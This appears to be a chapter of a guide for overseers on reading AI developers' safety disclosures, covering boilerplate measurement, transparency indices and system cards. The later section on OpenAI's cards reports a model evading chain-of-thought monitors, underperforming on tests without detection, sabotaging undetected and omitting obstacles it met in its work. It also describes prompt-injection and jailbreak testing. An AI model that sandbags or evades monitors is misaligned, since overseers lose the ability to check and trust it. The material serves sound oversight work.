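In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike: pressure from governments and powerful partners, imitation of successful organisations when nobody knows what works, and the shared training of professionals. All three are plausible in AI, where developers face the same laws and large customers, can read each other's safety frameworks, and hire from the same small pool of researchers. But these were hypotheses supported by illustrations, and similarity alone cannot confirm them. Timing is more informative. If a phrase spreads through the industry before anyone has evidence that the practice it describes works, imitation is the more likely explanation. If several developers adopt the phrase in the month after a new rule, they are probably responding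 to the rule.

Lauren Edelman studied how organisations respond to unclear laws. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what the term meant and how to measure their own compliance, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how they created equal-opportunity offices and rules, which served as visible symbols of compliance. Her evidence is firmer than Meyer and Rowan's, but it covers when the structures appeared and is little help in judging whether discrimination fell. An office created as a symbol may still handle complaints well. The parallel with AI is closest where a law requires "appropriate" testing and leaves the developer to define it. Companies in effect write the rule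 if regulators then accept their most common answer as the standard.

Checking can become ceremonial too. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors in Britain were increasingly inspecting organisations' systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations were reshaping themselves to be easy to audit. Such an auditor could confirm that Larkmoor has a signed, up-to-date red-teaming policy without asking about the nine successful attacks. Power's thesis is hard to test because it is so broad, with examples from financial auditing, universities and health care. Ritual checks may also have practical effects, since a company that expects an auditor will at least keep records. *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (Power, 2022) gives a self-critical account of the idea's origins and considers how others might develop it.

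If the economic account is right and companies are weighing costs and rewards, a buyer who pays for detail will get more of it. If the sociological account is right and companies are mainly displaying respectability, the same buyer may get a longer list of committees. An overseer can test this by rewarding companies for reporting results, such as success rates and delayed launches, and seeing whether they report those or only describe more procedures.

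### The case for boilerplate

Stock text has real advantages, and an overseer who tried to eliminate it would lose them.

One reason developers reuse answers is legal certainty. Lawyers reuse a clause partly because they know how courts and regulators have read it. Rewording the description of an unchanged control could lead a regulator to think the control has changed, or create an accidental promise. Stable text also makes real changes easy to find. If Larkmoor has described its approval rule in the same words for three years and then drops "two named officers", anyone comparing the documents will notice the omission.

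Developers also reuse answers to stay consistent across regimes. If a company describes the same safeguard differently to the EU, California and the OECD, readers have to work out whether the descriptions refer to the same thing. But even Partnership on AI, which favours standard documents, warns against settling on the lowest common denominator. A single answer that gives only what the least demanding regime requires will be consistent but of little use to the others.

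Small firms have the best reason to use stock text. If every specific answer cost $10,000, as in Larkmoor's example, answering the 39 questions on the first G7 form would cost $390,000. Microsoft could easily afford that, but a consultancy with fewer than ten employees could not. Requiring original prose would therefore favour large companies, whose answers are not necessarily more informative. Good templates can let a small firm state the few facts specific to it and use stock text for the rest.

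Finally, many practices really are the same. Hundreds of companies build products on the same few models, run them on the same cloud services and rely on the same suppliers' filters.

These arguments support reuse and standardised wording much better than they support vagueness. The argument from legal certainty comes closest to justifying vagueness, but that certainty mainly benefits the company. A developer may also have an honest reason to avoid committing to particular methods when a field is changing quickly, since a test it promises to run could turn out to be a bad one, but it could still report which test it ran last time.

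Reused text can be candid. A small company that sells an appointment-booking tool might write: "We do not test the underlying model for safety. We rely on the supplier's tests and have not checked them." Many other companies could send this answer unchanged, so it fails the substitution test. But a hospital that received it would still know it had to question the supplier or arrange its own tests.

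## Measuring how generic a set of answers is

The substitution test is slow on a large set of answers, and it gives only a yes or a no. The first 24 reports on the G7 form contained more than 900 answers, and comparing every pair of companies on every question would take more than 10,000 comparisons. Software can do the counting, and accounting researchers have worked on suitable measures for at least 15 years because investors complain about boilerplate in company annual reports, much as overseers do about AI developers' answers.

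An overseer can apply those measures to a questionnaire in five steps:

1. Collect every developer's answer to the same question, with its answers from earlier years, and remove duplicates. The 1,561 annual reports that Jaworski and Sutton collected for 2025 came from only 884 companies, partly because some companies had filed the same report in two formats. Such copies would look like perfect boilerplate. Answers that consist only of a link need a category of their own.
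2. Strip out the template's own words, including the question, the headings and any definitions or legal wording that everyone has to use.
3. Measure how much of the remaining text overlaps, both between developers and between years.
4. Grade how specific each answer is, with the three grades or with a count of names, numbers and dates.
5. Ask people to grade a sample by hand, and compare their grades with the software's.

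The third and fourth steps need separate scores because reuse and vagueness are different faults. Averaging the two scores would give similar results for a candid statement that many small firms share and an original sentence that contains no information.

### An overlap worked by hand

Suppose an overseer asks "How do you identify and mitigate risks before deployment?" and two developers reply:

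> We conduct regular red teaming to identify and mitigate risks before deployment.

> We conduct extensive red teaming to identify and mitigate risks before each release.

The first answer has 12 words and therefore nine four-word sequences, from "We conduct regular red" to "mitigate risks before deployment". The second has 13 words and ten sequences. Five sequences appear in both: "red teaming to identify", "teaming to identify and", "to identify and mitigate", "identify and mitigate risks" and "and mitigate risks before". That leaves 9 + 10 − 5 = 14 distinct sequences, so the overlap, known as the Jaccard similarity, is 5 ÷ 14, or 0.36.

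Two of the five shared sequences come from the question. If the overseer first removes every sequence that appears in the question, the answers share three of 11 sequences, and the overlap falls to 0.27. Companies often begin their answers on real forms by repeating the question, so the correction can be much larger there.

Now suppose the first developer rewrites its answer:

> Before a model goes live, we routinely have people attack it to find dangers and reduce them.

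The overlap with the second developer's answer is now zero, but the reader has learned nothing new. A developer could look original just by swapping in synonyms or having a language model reword the answer.

It is just as easy to produce the opposite error, a high overlap between answers that differ in substance. Suppose one developer writes "Of the 50 attacks attempted before release, nine succeeded" and another writes the same sentence with "forty" in place of "nine". The two answers share four of eight distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.5, which is higher than for the two red-teaming answers. Yet a buyer would probably treat these two developers very differently. The shared wording is standardised, which makes the comparison possible.

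Many researchers use *cosine similarity* instead, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts, ignoring word order. It runs from 0, when the texts have no words in common, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. If neither text repeats a word, it equals the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts. The original red-teaming answers share ten words, which gives 10 ÷ √(12 × 13), or 0.80. The same pair of sentences can score 0.36 or 0.80 depending on the method, so a claim that two developers' answers are "80% similar" means little unless the method is stated.

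### Phrases that most companies use

Comparing pairs of answers shows which companies resemble each other, but to find an industry's stock phrases, an overseer has to count phrases across the whole set. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015) did this in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, using English-language annual reports from more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States.

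Lang and Stice-Lawrence listed the four-word phrases in the reports and calculated the share of each country's reports that contained each one. They counted a phrase as boilerplate if it appeared in at least 60% of the reports but no more than 80%. They set the upper limit because the most common phrases turned out to be harmless ("as a result of") or to come from regulations and auditors' letters. Such a limit is a rough way to remove template text when no copy of the template is available. A report's boilerplate score was the percentage of its words in sentences that contained at least one flagged phrase. In their 2014 draft, the median score rose from 5.9% in 1998 to 7.9% in 2004, then fell to 5.4% in 2011.

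Companies whose reports had more boilerplate and denser prose tended to have fewer analysts following them, fewer institutional shareholders, and shares that were harder to trade. The main tests combined boilerplate with a readability index, so they can't show how much of the association was due to boilerplate alone. Lang and Stice-Lawrence stress that their inferences rest on correlations, and Chen and Li (2015), in *Discussion of "Textual analysis and international financial reporting"*, consider other explanations for the results.

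The study also suggests that convergence is not necessarily a bad sign. Lang and Stice-Lawrence used cosine similarity to compare each company's report with those of 30 companies of similar size in the same industry. When countries made international accounting standards compulsory, companies' reports became more like those of their peers but contained less boilerplate.

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, applied a similar method to 10-Ks, the annual reports that American public companies must file. They counted a phrase as boilerplate if at least 75% of companies used it in a given year, with no upper limit. On this measure, 29% of the words in the median 10-K were in boilerplate sentences. American filings may well contain more stock text than foreign ones, but the two definitions would also give different scores to the same report. An overseer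 who wants to follow a trend therefore needs to use the same definition throughout.

Between 1996 and 2013, the median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000, while the number of words in boilerplate sentences roughly tripled. Three subjects accounted for nearly all the extra length: the fair value of assets, internal controls and risk factors. In each case the text grew sharply when a new requirement took effect. Companies with volatile share prices had already been writing about their risks, so the rule requiring a risk section mainly produced more text from low-risk companies. Their text contained more boilerplate and fewer figures. However, companies tailored their fair-value disclosures better. Dyer and colleagues did not test whether readers learned less from the longer reports.

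As with the low-risk companies, a generic answer to an AI questionnaire may reflect how little a company has to report. A firm that only deploys someone else's model has little to say about training, and will probably supply stock text if the form requires an answer. Overseers should check that a question applied to a company before counting a generic answer against it.

They will also have far fewer documents than the accountants did. With 24 reports, the 60–80% rule would flag phrases that appear in 15 to 19 of them. With five developers, it would flag phrases that three or four of them use, and one company's rewording could change the result. For a group that small, comparing pairs of documents and reading the phrases they share works better.

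### Change from one year to the next

Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, used cosine similarity to score how much each company had changed the section of its 10-K in which managers discuss the year's results, compared with the year before. If a company has been through a big change and this section reads much as it did the previous year, investors probably learn little from it.

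Companies that had been through larger economic changes modified the section more. Share prices also moved more when a company with a heavily modified section filed its report, although analysts' earnings forecasts showed no such pattern. From 1997 to 2006, the period Brown and Tucker studied, the sections grew longer, but the modification scores fell and share prices came to respond less to the modifications. These two declines are closer to evidence of hollowing out than a low level of detail would be. But investors may have reacted less because they were getting the same news sooner from other sources.

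Heavy reuse is normal in these documents. In the median 10-K that Dyer and colleagues examined, about two-thirds of the words were in sentences that repeated a phrase of at least eight words from the previous year's report. A change in wording can therefore be informative. *Lazy Prices*, a finance paper, argues that such changes have large implications for what companies later do. It gives the example of NetApp, a data storage company whose reports were very similar from year to year until 2011.

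To use this measure on AI developers, an overseer also needs a list of what has changed at each company. An identical answer about testing is suspicious if Larkmoor has released two new models and had a security breach since its last report, but it may be right if Larkmoor has released nothing. The question must also stay the same, which rules out much of the G7 form between 2025 and 2026.

### Counting names, numbers and dates

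Overlap measures detect reuse, but vagueness has to be measured differently. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used software to count the names of people, places and organisations in each company's risk section, as well as percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and then divided the total by the number of words. For example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has two names in nine words, so it scores 0.22. A version that mentions only "one of our geographic segments" and "one supplier" scores zero. As a check, accounting students graded a random sample of risk sections by hand, and their grades correlated highly with the software's scores.

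More specific risk sections were associated with larger share-price movements, up or down, in the three days around the filing, and with more trading. To check whether companies that write specifically simply had more volatile shares, Hope and colleagues compared companies' 2006 scores with the market reaction to their filings from 2001 to 2004, before the risk section was compulsory, and found no relationship. The effect on prices and trading appeared only among companies with few commercial secrets to protect.

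They also looked at analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who publish a best-case and a worst-case valuation for each company. A wide gap should mean the analyst expects surprises. The gap predicted how far returns later departed from expectations, but only for companies with more specific risk sections. This finding is probably the most relevant to an overseer, who also has to judge how badly things could go.

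Their formula needs adapting, however. Larkmoor's substantive answer reported that the model wrote working attack code for nine of 50 software flaws. The formula would count "18%" but not "nine" or "50", because they are not percentages, money, times or dates. "Larkmoor, founded in Leeds in 2019, works with Microsoft and Google" contains five names and dates in 11 words, so it scores 0.45, twice as much as the sentence about China. A hospital would learn nothing about testing from it. An overseer should count the details that the question asks for, such as attacks attempted, attacks that succeeded and the dates of tests.

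*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) shows why an overseer should report the two kinds of score separately. It applied both the specificity count and a measure of wording shared with industry peers to American companies' risk sections. Judges deciding whether a company's warnings protected it from a lawsuit were less likely to find fault with longer and less specific warnings. After accounting for specificity, shared wording made no clear difference to the judges. But companies whose wording was closer to their peers' were less likely to get a letter criticising their risk sections from the American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Official guidance nevertheless warns against both vague and reused wording. The findings fit the idea that fear of liability makes developers vague.

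Taken together, the two scores suggest what to do with an answer.

| Overlap with other developers | Detail | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | "We employ rigorous red-teaming" | Ask for one figure and one date |
| High | High | Two developers paste in the same laboratory's account of its test | Get each developer's results |
| Low | Low | "We treat each launch as a promise to people we will never meet" | Ask for one figure and one date |
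| Low | High | Larkmoor's account of six testers and 50 flaws | Check it against records |

### The AI Risk Observatory

Jaworski and Sutton's *AI Risk Observatory*, dated October 2026, covers 9,821 annual reports published between 2020 and early 2026 by 1,362 UK-listed companies. A keyword search found 24,189 passages about AI. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash then labelled each passage by whether it described the company's use of AI, a risk from AI, an AI supplier or actual harm. It also gave each passage of the first three kinds one of the three grades.

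The grading instructions included "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" as an example of boilerplate. To count as substantive, a passage must be as specific as, for example, a statement that the company has allocated £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a given quarter.

| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI risk | Reports graded substantive on AI risk |
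|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Both percentages are shares of all reports. Among the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, 10.4% were substantive, 78.5% moderate and 11.0% boilerplate. Most of these reports named a risk without explaining how it might arise or what the company was doing about it, and an overseer who searched only for stock text would have missed these vague answers.

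The model judged each passage without comparing it with other companies' reports, so the 11% reflects how generic the text sounds, not how much of it was copied. Many of the moderate passages may also be widely used. Each report received the most common grade among its passages, with ties going to the higher grade. A report with one substantive passage and two moderate ones therefore counts as moderate, so more than 4.3% of reports may contain something substantive about AI risk.

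Companies were much more specific about other subjects. Of the reports that described a company's own use of AI, 33.8% were substantive, more than three times the share for risk. The share was 64.5% for reports that mentioned AI suppliers, but that comparison is unfair because naming a supplier already meets much of the standard for the top grade. Fear of liability could explain the gap between use and risk, but so could companies having used AI for longer than they had managed its risks.

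To test the method, one person labelled 474 passages from 30 reports by 15 companies. The model found 97% of the passages that described a risk from AI, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risks were correct. This is accurate enough to support the finding that mentions rose steeply. The model did much worse at sorting risks into ten categories, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.33 between its labels and the person's. Jaworski and Sutton think much of this disagreement arose because the model assigned more labels, often valid ones.

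They give no such figure for the three grades, so the split between boilerplate, moderate and substantive depends on a language model's judgement that nobody has publicly compared with a person's. The person who did the labelling also reviewed every disagreement with the model and decided which label was right, which may have biased the benchmark towards the model's answers. All 30 reports were published by large companies in 2023 or 2024, so the test provides little evidence about small companies or earlier years.

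### American filings and the case for a second reader

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 American companies for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% in the filings for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. The trend is close to the British one, although the two studies searched for different words and Jaworski and Sutton assign years by publication date.

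The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. This sample is more relevant to AI developers than the British one because it includes ten of the largest American technology firms, among them Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The large technology firms often blamed AI's risks to society on misuse by others and rarely acknowledged their own part in creating those risks. When they discussed the limits of their own systems, they usually used general or hypothetical terms. Some companies were more concrete. Cognizant, an IT services firm, wrote that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias could cost enough to affect its profit margins.

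Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that companies of every kind relied on broad boilerplate, but they acknowledge that they had no systematic method for measuring how much. Their 43% figure is the share of companies that mention AI risk. Their conclusion about boilerplate is an impression from careful reading, so the study does not show what share of AI disclosures is boilerplate.

Their hand-checking was stronger than Jaworski and Sutton's in one respect, because two people labelled every sentence independently. The two labellers agreed 82% of the time on whether a sentence described a competitive risk and 93% of the time on whether it described a risk to society. *Cohen's kappa* was 0.60 for competitive risks and 0.82 for risks to society. This measure corrects for agreement by chance, and equals 1 when two readers always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. These figures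 concern only the type of risk, and neither study reports how often two people would agree that an answer is vague.

Anyone who grades answers should check how consistent the grading is on their own set, and raw agreement is a poor guide when one grade dominates. Two readers who assigned the three grades at random, in the proportions of the British study, would still agree about 64% of the time, mostly because both would often choose "moderate". If two real readers agree on 82% of answers, kappa is (0.82 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64), or 0.50, which means their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect.

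The choice of sample matters for the same reason. A random 50 answers from a set like the British one would include only about five substantive ones, too few to show whether the software recognises them. It is better to draw 20 from each grade and give them to two readers who have not seen how the software graded them. The readers should also look at some answers with low overlap, since these will include paraphrased stock text. If the readers keep disagreeing about the same kind of answer, the definition of the grade probably needs another sentence.

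### Text and conduct

All these measures assess only the wording, so a false account of Larkmoor's testing would score as well as a true one. Share price movements after a specific disclosure don't solve this problem, because they show only that investors treated the disclosure as news, and investors might do the same with an invented figure.

When a report doesn't mention harm or risk, the omission is no easier to interpret. The model in the British study flagged harm from AI in only seven of the 9,821 reports, and when Jaworski and Sutton read the passages, only four of the reports described harm that had actually happened. This is weak evidence that AI has harmed almost no one in Britain since 2020, because companies report such incidents elsewhere, if they report them at all. Similarly, 55% of the 2025 reports from data infrastructure companies described using AI, but only 10% mentioned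 it as a risk. There were only 20 such reports, and we can't tell from the text whether these companies saw little risk or were following the habits of their industry.

Rules on reporting also affect the scores. AI risk appeared in 57.8% of the 2025 reports from companies identified as being on the London Stock Exchange's main market, compared with 6.4% from AIM, its market for smaller companies. AIM companies also have lighter governance requirements, so the gap may have little to do with how carefully they use AI. The same caution applies when comparing an AI developer that has to file under California's law with one that answers only voluntary questionnaires.

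The scores are therefore more useful for choosing which answers to follow up on than for ranking developers. A published ranking would also be easy to manipulate. Larkmoor could improve its position in an afternoon by rewording its stock phrases and adding its testers' names and a few dates, without running another test.

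## Reading model cards and system cards

Software can pick out the documents that need a closer look, but someone still has to read them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. Much of a card changes little between releases, so an overseer can save time by sorting its statements before evaluating them.

### Marking up a card

The reader needs to compare the new card with the same developer's previous card for a comparable model. The reader can then classify each statement in the new card as template text, text carried over from an earlier card, or a finding about this model.

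Suppose Larkmoor publishes a card for its next model, Larkmoor 4. "We consider safety at every stage of development" is template text, because any developer could write it. "Two named officers must approve any copying of the model weights" is specific to Larkmoor, but it also appeared in the previous model's card, so the reader marks it as carried over. "The model wrote working attack code for four of 50 flaws that we had not used in training" is a finding, because someone had to test Larkmoor 4 to write it and the result could have been different.

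Some statements are harder to classify as boilerplate or findings. "As before, outside testers found no severe problems" sounds like reused text, but it is a finding if testers examined the new model. A date, a tester's name or a figure that differs from the last card can help the reader tell which it is.

For each finding, the reader then asks what decision it could change. Imagining a worse result helps. If Larkmoor 4 had written working code for 40 of the 50 flaws, Larkmoor might have delayed the release, and a bank might have refused to connect the model to its systems. If a general-knowledge score had been two points lower, probably nobody would have acted differently, so a busy reader can leave that page for later.

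These marks are not grades, because a carried-over statement may be the most important one in the card if something, such as a security breach, should have changed it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skips the parts of a system card that look exactly as expected, but accepts that they need to be there in case something goes wrong.

### What surveys of model cards count

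Researchers who study model cards in bulk mostly record which sections developers have filled in. In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers completed the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Many cards therefore explained how a model was trained but not how well it worked or where it failed.

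At the end of 2025, the *AI Transparency Atlas* found evaluation metrics in nearly all of its 100 cards. The higher share may reflect progress, but it may also reflect the choice of cards, since a sample of 32,000 will include many obscure projects.

The same project also scored the documentation of 50 models on a 100-point scale. For each of 23 topics, software searched for what the developer had published, and three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. This cost less than $3 in total. Developers did worst on deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. However, some of the models are vision models, for which a test of deception may make little sense. The weights are also questionable, since red-teaming results earn at most one point in 100, the same as naming the organisation that developed the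 model.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as they stood on 11 January 2026.

| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

A safety field can be filled in without reporting any findings. The researchers searched the cards for terms from a US government list of AI risks, and 256 cards contained at least one term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A search like this would count a one-line disclaimer as well as a laboratory test. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content" and omit how the model was tested, how it failed or what kind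 of attack breaks its safeguards.

They also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models influenced theirs. Many developers train on text that another company's model wrote, or on its judgements of which answers are better. A hospital that adopts such a model can't tell whether the model's refusal patterns came from its developer or from a system the developer never examined.

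Among the 500 popular models studied, those with more downloads did not have fuller documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a card contained. This suggests that users do little to reward a careful card, but it does not show how popular models compare with obscure ones.

### Copying or a house format

Chae and colleagues also used software to place the cards on a map, with texts of similar meaning close together. Cards from several of the larger developers formed distinct clusters, while those from many others were scattered.

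The clusters could mean that developers paste old text into new cards, or that each developer has a house format and fills it in afresh each time. The map can't distinguish the two because it reflects whole cards, including product names, headings and licence terms that would recur either way. Many of the models are also closely related. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 96 of the 500, and cards for two sizes of the same model may legitimately share most of their text.

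An overseer could check whether similar cards share a house format or copied text by taking two cards from the same cluster, removing the names and headings, and comparing the safety sections side by side. With a house format, the sentences would match but the dates, tests and scores would differ. If the text was copied, the cards would either contain no scores or give identical scores for two different models, which would need an explanation.

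In either case, clustering by developer differs from the problem that critics of boilerplate usually describe. If all developers used the same stock text, their cards would mix together on the map. Chae and colleagues object instead that each developer decides what to disclose, so readers cannot compare models from different developers. They propose a standard safety card covering a model's origins, the training that shaped its behaviour, and the results of safety tests.

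### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Surveys of cards cover only what developers choose to include. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) instead listed facts outsiders might want and checked whether each company had disclosed them. The index scores companies out of 100, with indicators covering the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after release. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good disclosure.

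The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports and scored 13 of the companies. They compiled the information themselves for six of the 13, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into taking part.

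The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. This fall isn't clear evidence of hollowing out, because the researchers had changed many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Comparing the same companies over time removes the effect of the additions. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The smallest of these falls could easily come from the new indicators. Mistral's may be partly due to its not submitting a report, which every company scored in 2024 had done. Meta did submit one, so that can't explain its fall.

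The clearest evidence of decline is independent of the scores. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy its training used and how much carbon it emitted. In 2025 it omitted these figures, but it was still among the three most transparent companies.

A high score in one survey does not guarantee a high score in another. In the *AI Transparency Atlas*, xAI was among the leaders, with about 80%. The Atlas and the index were finished within weeks of each other, but they score different disclosures. The Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points for safety tests and severe risks, which developers commonly cover in their cards. Much of the index concerns training data, computing power and the use of models after release, where Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive. An overseer who cites either score should say which facts it covers.

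The most useful result for someone reading a system card is that companies tended to publish many evaluations but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a high score may mean only that the model had seen the answers.

### OpenAI's cards from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) is a good one to practise on because OpenAI compares the model throughout with its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the card for the next flagship, GPT-6.2, on 17 November.

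The cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra both open with a numbered list of the most important things to know. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI called its safeguards "our most robust yet", and in the later Astra card, it called Astra its most robust frontier model to date. Any developer could write such phrases about a new release, although the scores behind them are findings.

The section on training data is mostly template text. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra, like its other models, on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Nine months earlier, the same passage in OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) was longer and named three broad sources: the public internet, partners, and people such as users and trainers. The new version names none, which makes it slightly less informative. The loss is small because the old list would have fitted most developers.

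OpenAI dropped two tests of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had almost perfect scores. These tests can no longer show improvement, but they could still reveal that a later model had got worse, so a reader might ask whether OpenAI still runs them privately. OpenAI kept the automated attacks it had introduced with GPT-5.6. On the indirect ones, which use third-party content, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means about one attack in 480 got through, compared with one in 27 before.

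It also added a set of *alignment* tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) avoided a weakness in Larkmoor's first test, which reused the flaws that Larkmoor had trained against. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training. But the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI acknowledges that those models' lower scores are to be expected. The test is better evidence that Astra resists these attacks than of how much it improves on earlier models.

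The most unfavourable finding concerns OpenAI's monitors, which read the model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes before it answers. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI points out that it had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra was less likely overall to break security rules. But the previous item in the same list presents monitoring as an additional layer of protection, so a customer who read only that item would trust monitoring too much.

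The table applies the three marks to statements from the card.

| Statement | Mark | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained the model on diverse, filtered data | Template | None |
| OpenAI introduced harder safety tests because models had nearly mastered the old ones | Carried over | Which scores to compare |
| Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections | Finding | Whether to let it read email from strangers |
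| Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability | Finding | How tightly to guard the model |
| Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to | Finding | How far to rely on monitoring |
| OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health questions, on 22 September | Finding | Which figures a hospital should use |

As the last row suggests, a card can change after publication. OpenAI had misconfigured the health test. It also removed a chart about how the model reasons about being graded, to reduce confusion. Anthropic corrected its Fable 5 card two days after publication, partly because some figures named the wrong model. A reader who relies on a card should save a copy and note its date. Both companies publish change logs, which makes this easier. The *AI Transparency Atlas* found that developers often fail to update their documents even after major changes to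 a model.

Tests can be difficult to follow from one card to the next. In September, OpenAI listed a test called "Coding Deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, lists "Blocker Deception" in the same place, and readers can't tell from the name alone how much of the test changed. The update also has no heading for the honeypot test, which checks whether a model takes a planted opportunity to misbehave. That test is back in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published less than three weeks later for GPT-6.1 Terra. A test's absence from one card is therefore a reason to ask about it, but not proof that the developer has abandoned it.

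OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts its assessment of the most severe risks near the front, whereas the Astra card's started on page 71. The new order helps a reader who has only an hour, but the finding on monitoring had not improved. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's results showing that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests and gave more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A reader who had marked the September finding would recognise this as a trend.

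### Damaging findings and release decisions

These cards are hard to reconcile with a simple story of hollowing out. OpenAI told customers that one of its safeguards had become less dependable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The card for the next version, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in scientific work. A lawyer trying to minimise a company's exposure would not have suggested these statements, and a competitor could not have pasted them into its own card.

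Some apparent admissions do less harm to a developer than others. A statement that a model has reached a critical level of hacking ability may worry a regulator, but it also advertises a powerful product. Disclosing the decline in monitorability is better evidence of candour because it doesn't make the product more appealing.

Selection also affects which results appear in cards. Developers normally publish a card when they release a model, so a result bad enough to stop a release may never appear in one. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 card, that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The cards cover only the models that eventually met those requirements.

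The more serious gap is between the findings and the decision to release. Anthropic's tests of whether Mythos 5.2 could help with biological weapons show how large this gap can be. Graders estimated that experts who used the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 for the company's Opus 5.5. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they had needed the model's help to finish within the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk.

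This is substantive, with named tests, figures and a comparison. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks how much higher the number would have to be to change it. Without an answer, a reader can't tell whether the model was close to the threshold or far below it, or whether the next model's 20 days would matter. He also accuses Anthropic of a worse failure on a separate threshold for autonomy, which he argues the model should have triggered. He bases this partly on an estimate by METR, the testing organisation, that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

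Developers can reasonably argue that, because each test is imperfect, a company that combines several with expert judgement may decide better than one that follows a single number chosen in advance. A published number would also give staff a target to stay just below. But a company can still explain afterwards which results most influenced its decision and what would have changed it.

OpenAI does this for some findings and not others. After concluding that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber capability, it encrypted copies of the model, restricted its use within the company at first, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. The reader can see what the finding changed. OpenAI also writes that it takes the decline in monitorability seriously and is still investigating, but it does not say how bad the result would have had to be to delay the release.

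In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledged that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. It added instructions to its coding tool, Codex, and reported that these substantially reduced the omissions. Customers who use the models through Codex can rely on that correction, and others know to add similar instructions.

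## Judging safety frameworks and filings required by law

A system card describes the tests a developer ran and what it did about the results, while a safety framework should state beforehand which results would delay a release. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so vague wording in a framework can now affect whether a company has broken the law.

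### Testing a commitment

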